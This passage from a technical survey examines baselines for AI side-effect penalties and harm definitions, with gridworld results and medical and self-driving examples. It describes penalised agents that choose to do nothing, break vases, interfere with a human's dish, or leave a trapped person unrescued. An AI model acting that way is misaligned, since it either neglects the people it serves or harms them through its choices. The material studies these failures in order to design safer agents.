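The shortcut is better than the careful route whenever λ is below 1, but the careful route is better than doing nothing only when λ is below 0.6. The agent therefore never takes the careful route. It breaks the vase if λ is below two thirds and does nothing if λ is above two thirds. If the weather didn't count, any λ above 1 would produce the behaviour the designer wants.

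Lindner and colleagues think this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks. Sensitivity to an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem because the agent can usually manage without that action. An agent that predicts the future more accurately has a stronger incentive to do nothing, since it can foresee more of the differences its movements will make.

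Describing the world in less detail is a partial remedy, because small differences disappear. But some differences grow until even a coarse description includes them, and an advanced agent might change how it represents the world. Another remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single sequences of events. If the weather is unpredictable anyway, the chance of rain next month may be nearly the same whether or not the robot moves, even though the actual weather would differ. Armstrong and Levinstein had argued for comparing probabilities in 2017, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no practical method that did so.

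Inaction is also a strange baseline when the agent could make things better. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. It may therefore choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A penalty on all changes would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do it.

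Lindner and colleagues also criticise the use of no-ops in rollouts after the agent's own action. If the agent jumps and the rollout continues with no-ops, the agent does nothing to land safely, so the penalty may include a fall that it would have avoided. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy. This would include the landing, but the penalty for an action would then change as the agent learned.

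### A baseline policy in place of a single action

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues replace the single no-op with a baseline policy that the designer has to supply. The policy can specify a different action in each state, so in principle it could be "follow the road".

Their method gives the agent an extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later. At each step, the calculation goes as follows:

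1. Run the baseline policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken. This gives a reference state.
2. Draw a possible future task at random. Each task is to reach one particular state.
3. Imagine the agent heading for that state from where it is now, and a second, reference agent heading for it from the reference state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other.
4. Give the agent a reward of 1 when both have arrived, discounted by the time this takes.

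If the agent needs a steps to reach the goal state and the reference agent needs b steps, the value of the task in a deterministic environment is γᵐ, where m is the larger of a and b. With γ = 0.99 and b = 10, an agent that needs 14 steps gets 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.869. An agent that needs 4 steps gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, the same as if it had needed 10. The agent therefore loses value if it is slower than the reference agent but gains none by being faster. If the reference agent can never reach the state, the task's value is zero whatever the agent does.

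In Sushi, this removes the agent's reason to take the dish from the human, because tasks that need an intact dish are worth nothing once the human has eaten it in the reference sequence.

In deterministic environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The loss of reachability for one state is γᵇ − γᵐ, and the agent can't influence γᵇ, so reducing the loss is the same as increasing γᵐ. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that in such environments no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, because m can't be smaller than b and equals b when the agent follows the baseline. The proof works for any baseline policy, even a foolish one. If the designer chose "always walk left", an agent with no other task would have no reason to do anything else.

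Chance events complicate the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. The designer therefore wants to compare the agent with a reference sequence in which the person does the same thing as in the actual run. A simulator can repeat the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

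They tested the method in five gridworlds, including the familiar Sushi and Box. Sushi tests for interference, and the other four test for side effects. In Vase, which isn't the conveyor-belt game of the same name, the shortest path runs into a vase. In the two Soko-coin games, the agent collects coins among boxes, which it can push into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The approximate versions use a neural network to estimate the values of future tasks.

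| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For staying able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
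| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline makes a difference only in Sushi. In the other games, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the reference agent waits at the start. The evidence that a baseline policy prevents interference therefore comes from one small environment.

The experiments also used the ordinary no-op as the baseline policy, so they don't test the benefit of being able to choose a different baseline. The agents learned what the no-op did by trying it, and in any state where they had not yet tried it, they assumed that it changed nothing. That assumption is wrong whenever the belt is moving, but the results were similar to those with an exact model of the no-op.

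### Default actions in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm face a similar choice of comparison. Under a common philosophical account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They observe that the account seems to call for a comparison with doing nothing, but they compare the action with a default action that the user of the formula chooses. The expected harm of an action a, with ā as the default, is

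E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))],

where U(a) is how well off the person is after the action, U(ā) is how well off the same person would have been after the default, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Like a side-effect penalty that counts only losses, the formula ignores cases in which the action leaves the person better off.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 2 kills 10% of the patients who receive it when they would have survived untreated, while treatment 1 causes no such deaths.

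The same model gives different results with other defaults. Richens and colleagues assume that three things are independent: whether a patient would recover untreated, whether treatment 1 works and whether the patient is allergic to treatment 2. The table shows the resulting probability that a patient dies after the action but would have survived after the default.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
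|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

An action causes no harm when it is itself the default, just as ∅ always has a penalty of zero in AUP. A doctor who does nothing causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but causes more harm than a doctor who gives treatment 2 if the default is treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues use an example to show that the facts of a situation may not determine the default. Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happier. If Alice is a friend, the natural default is that she keeps the clubs, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him. The available actions and their effects on Bob are the same in both versions, but her obligation to him differs.

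"Leave things alone" can also be ambiguous. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can enlarge or shrink the investment, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. Richens and colleagues treat leaving the investment unchanged as the default, so by definition it causes no harm. If cancelling were the default, leaving the investment unchanged would have an expected harm of about $31, because the return is often below $80.

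*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes that person to end up below the default. The default can vary with context, and people may disagree about it. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because some disputes about harm are disputes about the default. For example, if a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found, the patient's family and the hospital may agree about what happened but disagree about what the patient was entitled to expect.

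They also describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the other car in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs up to ten seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries, so compared with doing nothing, it has helped Bob. Bob instead compares steering into the fence with alerting him, and says that he could have swerved around the obstacle unharmed. As on the winding road, almost any other action looks good compared with doing nothing.

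Richens and colleagues object that using one default level of well-being to assess two people's actions can give the wrong answer. Suppose Eve robs Bob, and wouldn't have dared to if Alice had given him a golf club. The robbery counts as harm only if the default is above Bob's level of well-being after he is robbed. But Alice's decision to keep her clubs also causes Bob to fall below that default, so it counts as harm too. If each person has a default action instead, Alice's can be to keep her clubs and Eve's can be not to rob anyone. This gives the intuitive answer that only Eve harmed Bob, but the person using the formula has to choose both default actions.

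### Standing by while someone is trapped

The stepwise inaction baseline has remained in use despite these criticisms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalise the same effect repeatedly and doesn't penalise an agent that does nothing.

The second reason does not fit the paper's test well. The test comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the gridworld version, the agent has to reach a goal and can move, smash adjacent vats or do nothing. Smashing a vat is an irreversible side effect, but it is also the only way to free a person trapped inside.

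The table shows how often the agent rescued the trapped person in four layouts. The first column of results is for an agent with only the task reward. The other columns are for agents that also had a side-effect penalty based on the no-op, an "empathy" reward for improving the other person's prospects, or both.

| Layout | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
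| Basic | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shape | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Smash and detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

In the basic layout, the agent with only the task reward smashes the vat because it is in the way, which frees the person by accident. Adding the penalty almost eliminates these rescues. Smashing the vat scores worse than the no-op under the penalty, but leaving the person trapped incurs no penalty because the no-op has the same result.

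The empathy reward solves this problem in all four layouts, although it also uses the no-op as its point of comparison. It measures how much better or worse the other person's prospects are after the agent's action than after ∅. The designers could therefore keep the same baseline, but had to add a second term that rewards the agent for improving on inaction. The original penalty is still useful when nobody is trapped. In a basic layout without a person, it raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%, whereas with the empathy reward alone the agent smashed nearly all of them.

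### No agent instead of no action

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with a baseline value, the expected value to the designer of a world in which nobody deployed the agent. An agent that performs below this baseline has made things worse overall.

They distinguish the baseline value from the baselines in side-effect penalties. A penalty uses its baseline to measure and limit how much the agent changes its environment, whereas the baseline value is a standard for judging how well the agent has performed. An agent that greatly improves a city has a large impact but performs well above the baseline value.

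Marklund and colleagues represent the absence of an agent by adding a separate transition matrix, P∅, to the Markov decision process. It gives the probability of each next state when there is no agent. This is similar to the switched-off definition of a no-op, except that the agent is absent throughout and P∅ doesn't have to match the transition matrix of any action. The modeller has to supply P∅ because the other parts of the process don't determine it.

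Their gridworld shows how different "no action" and "no agent" can be. The grid has 48 × 48 squares and wraps around at the edges. One square is best for the designer and another is worst. Past human activity has brought the state close to the best square. With no agent, people continue this work, and at each step the state moves one square closer with probability 0.8. With an agent, the agent chooses whether the state moves left, right, up or down, or stays where it is.

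The baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the further improvement that people would make. An agent that always chose "stay" would keep the starting position but prevent the improvement, so its value would be 4.1, almost half below the baseline, even though "stay" meets the no-change definition.

To express how bad such a loss is, Marklund and colleagues use a second reference point, the orthogonal value. It is the value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as one in which every state is random. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, this would mean replacing a carefully built city with a random arrangement of blocks. For a number η between 0 and 1, they call a performance V "η-catastrophic" if

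V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅,

where V⊥ is the orthogonal value and V∅ is the baseline value. Knocking over a vase puts an agent only slightly below V∅, so it counts as catastrophic only for very small η. In the gridworld, V⊥ is 0. The agent that always stays put therefore counts as η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47, or nearly halfway to the loss of everything people have achieved.

That result depends on the gridworld's assumption that the agent's moves replace human activity. In Marklund and colleagues' Minecraft example, a person keeps building alongside the AI, so an AI that did nothing would probably leave the value close to the baseline.

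Marklund and colleagues also consider using a random agent as the reference point, as DQN's developers did to set the zero point of their Atari score scale. In Minecraft, random actions would hardly affect a city, so the result would be slightly below the baseline value. In a more fragile environment, random actions could destroy nearly everything. They therefore reject random play as a substitute for either of their reference values.

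In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy proposed another point of comparison for agents that can hand any decision to a person, namely an agent that always does so. On the winding road, that agent would leave the driving to a human, so spilled coffee would count as a side effect again.
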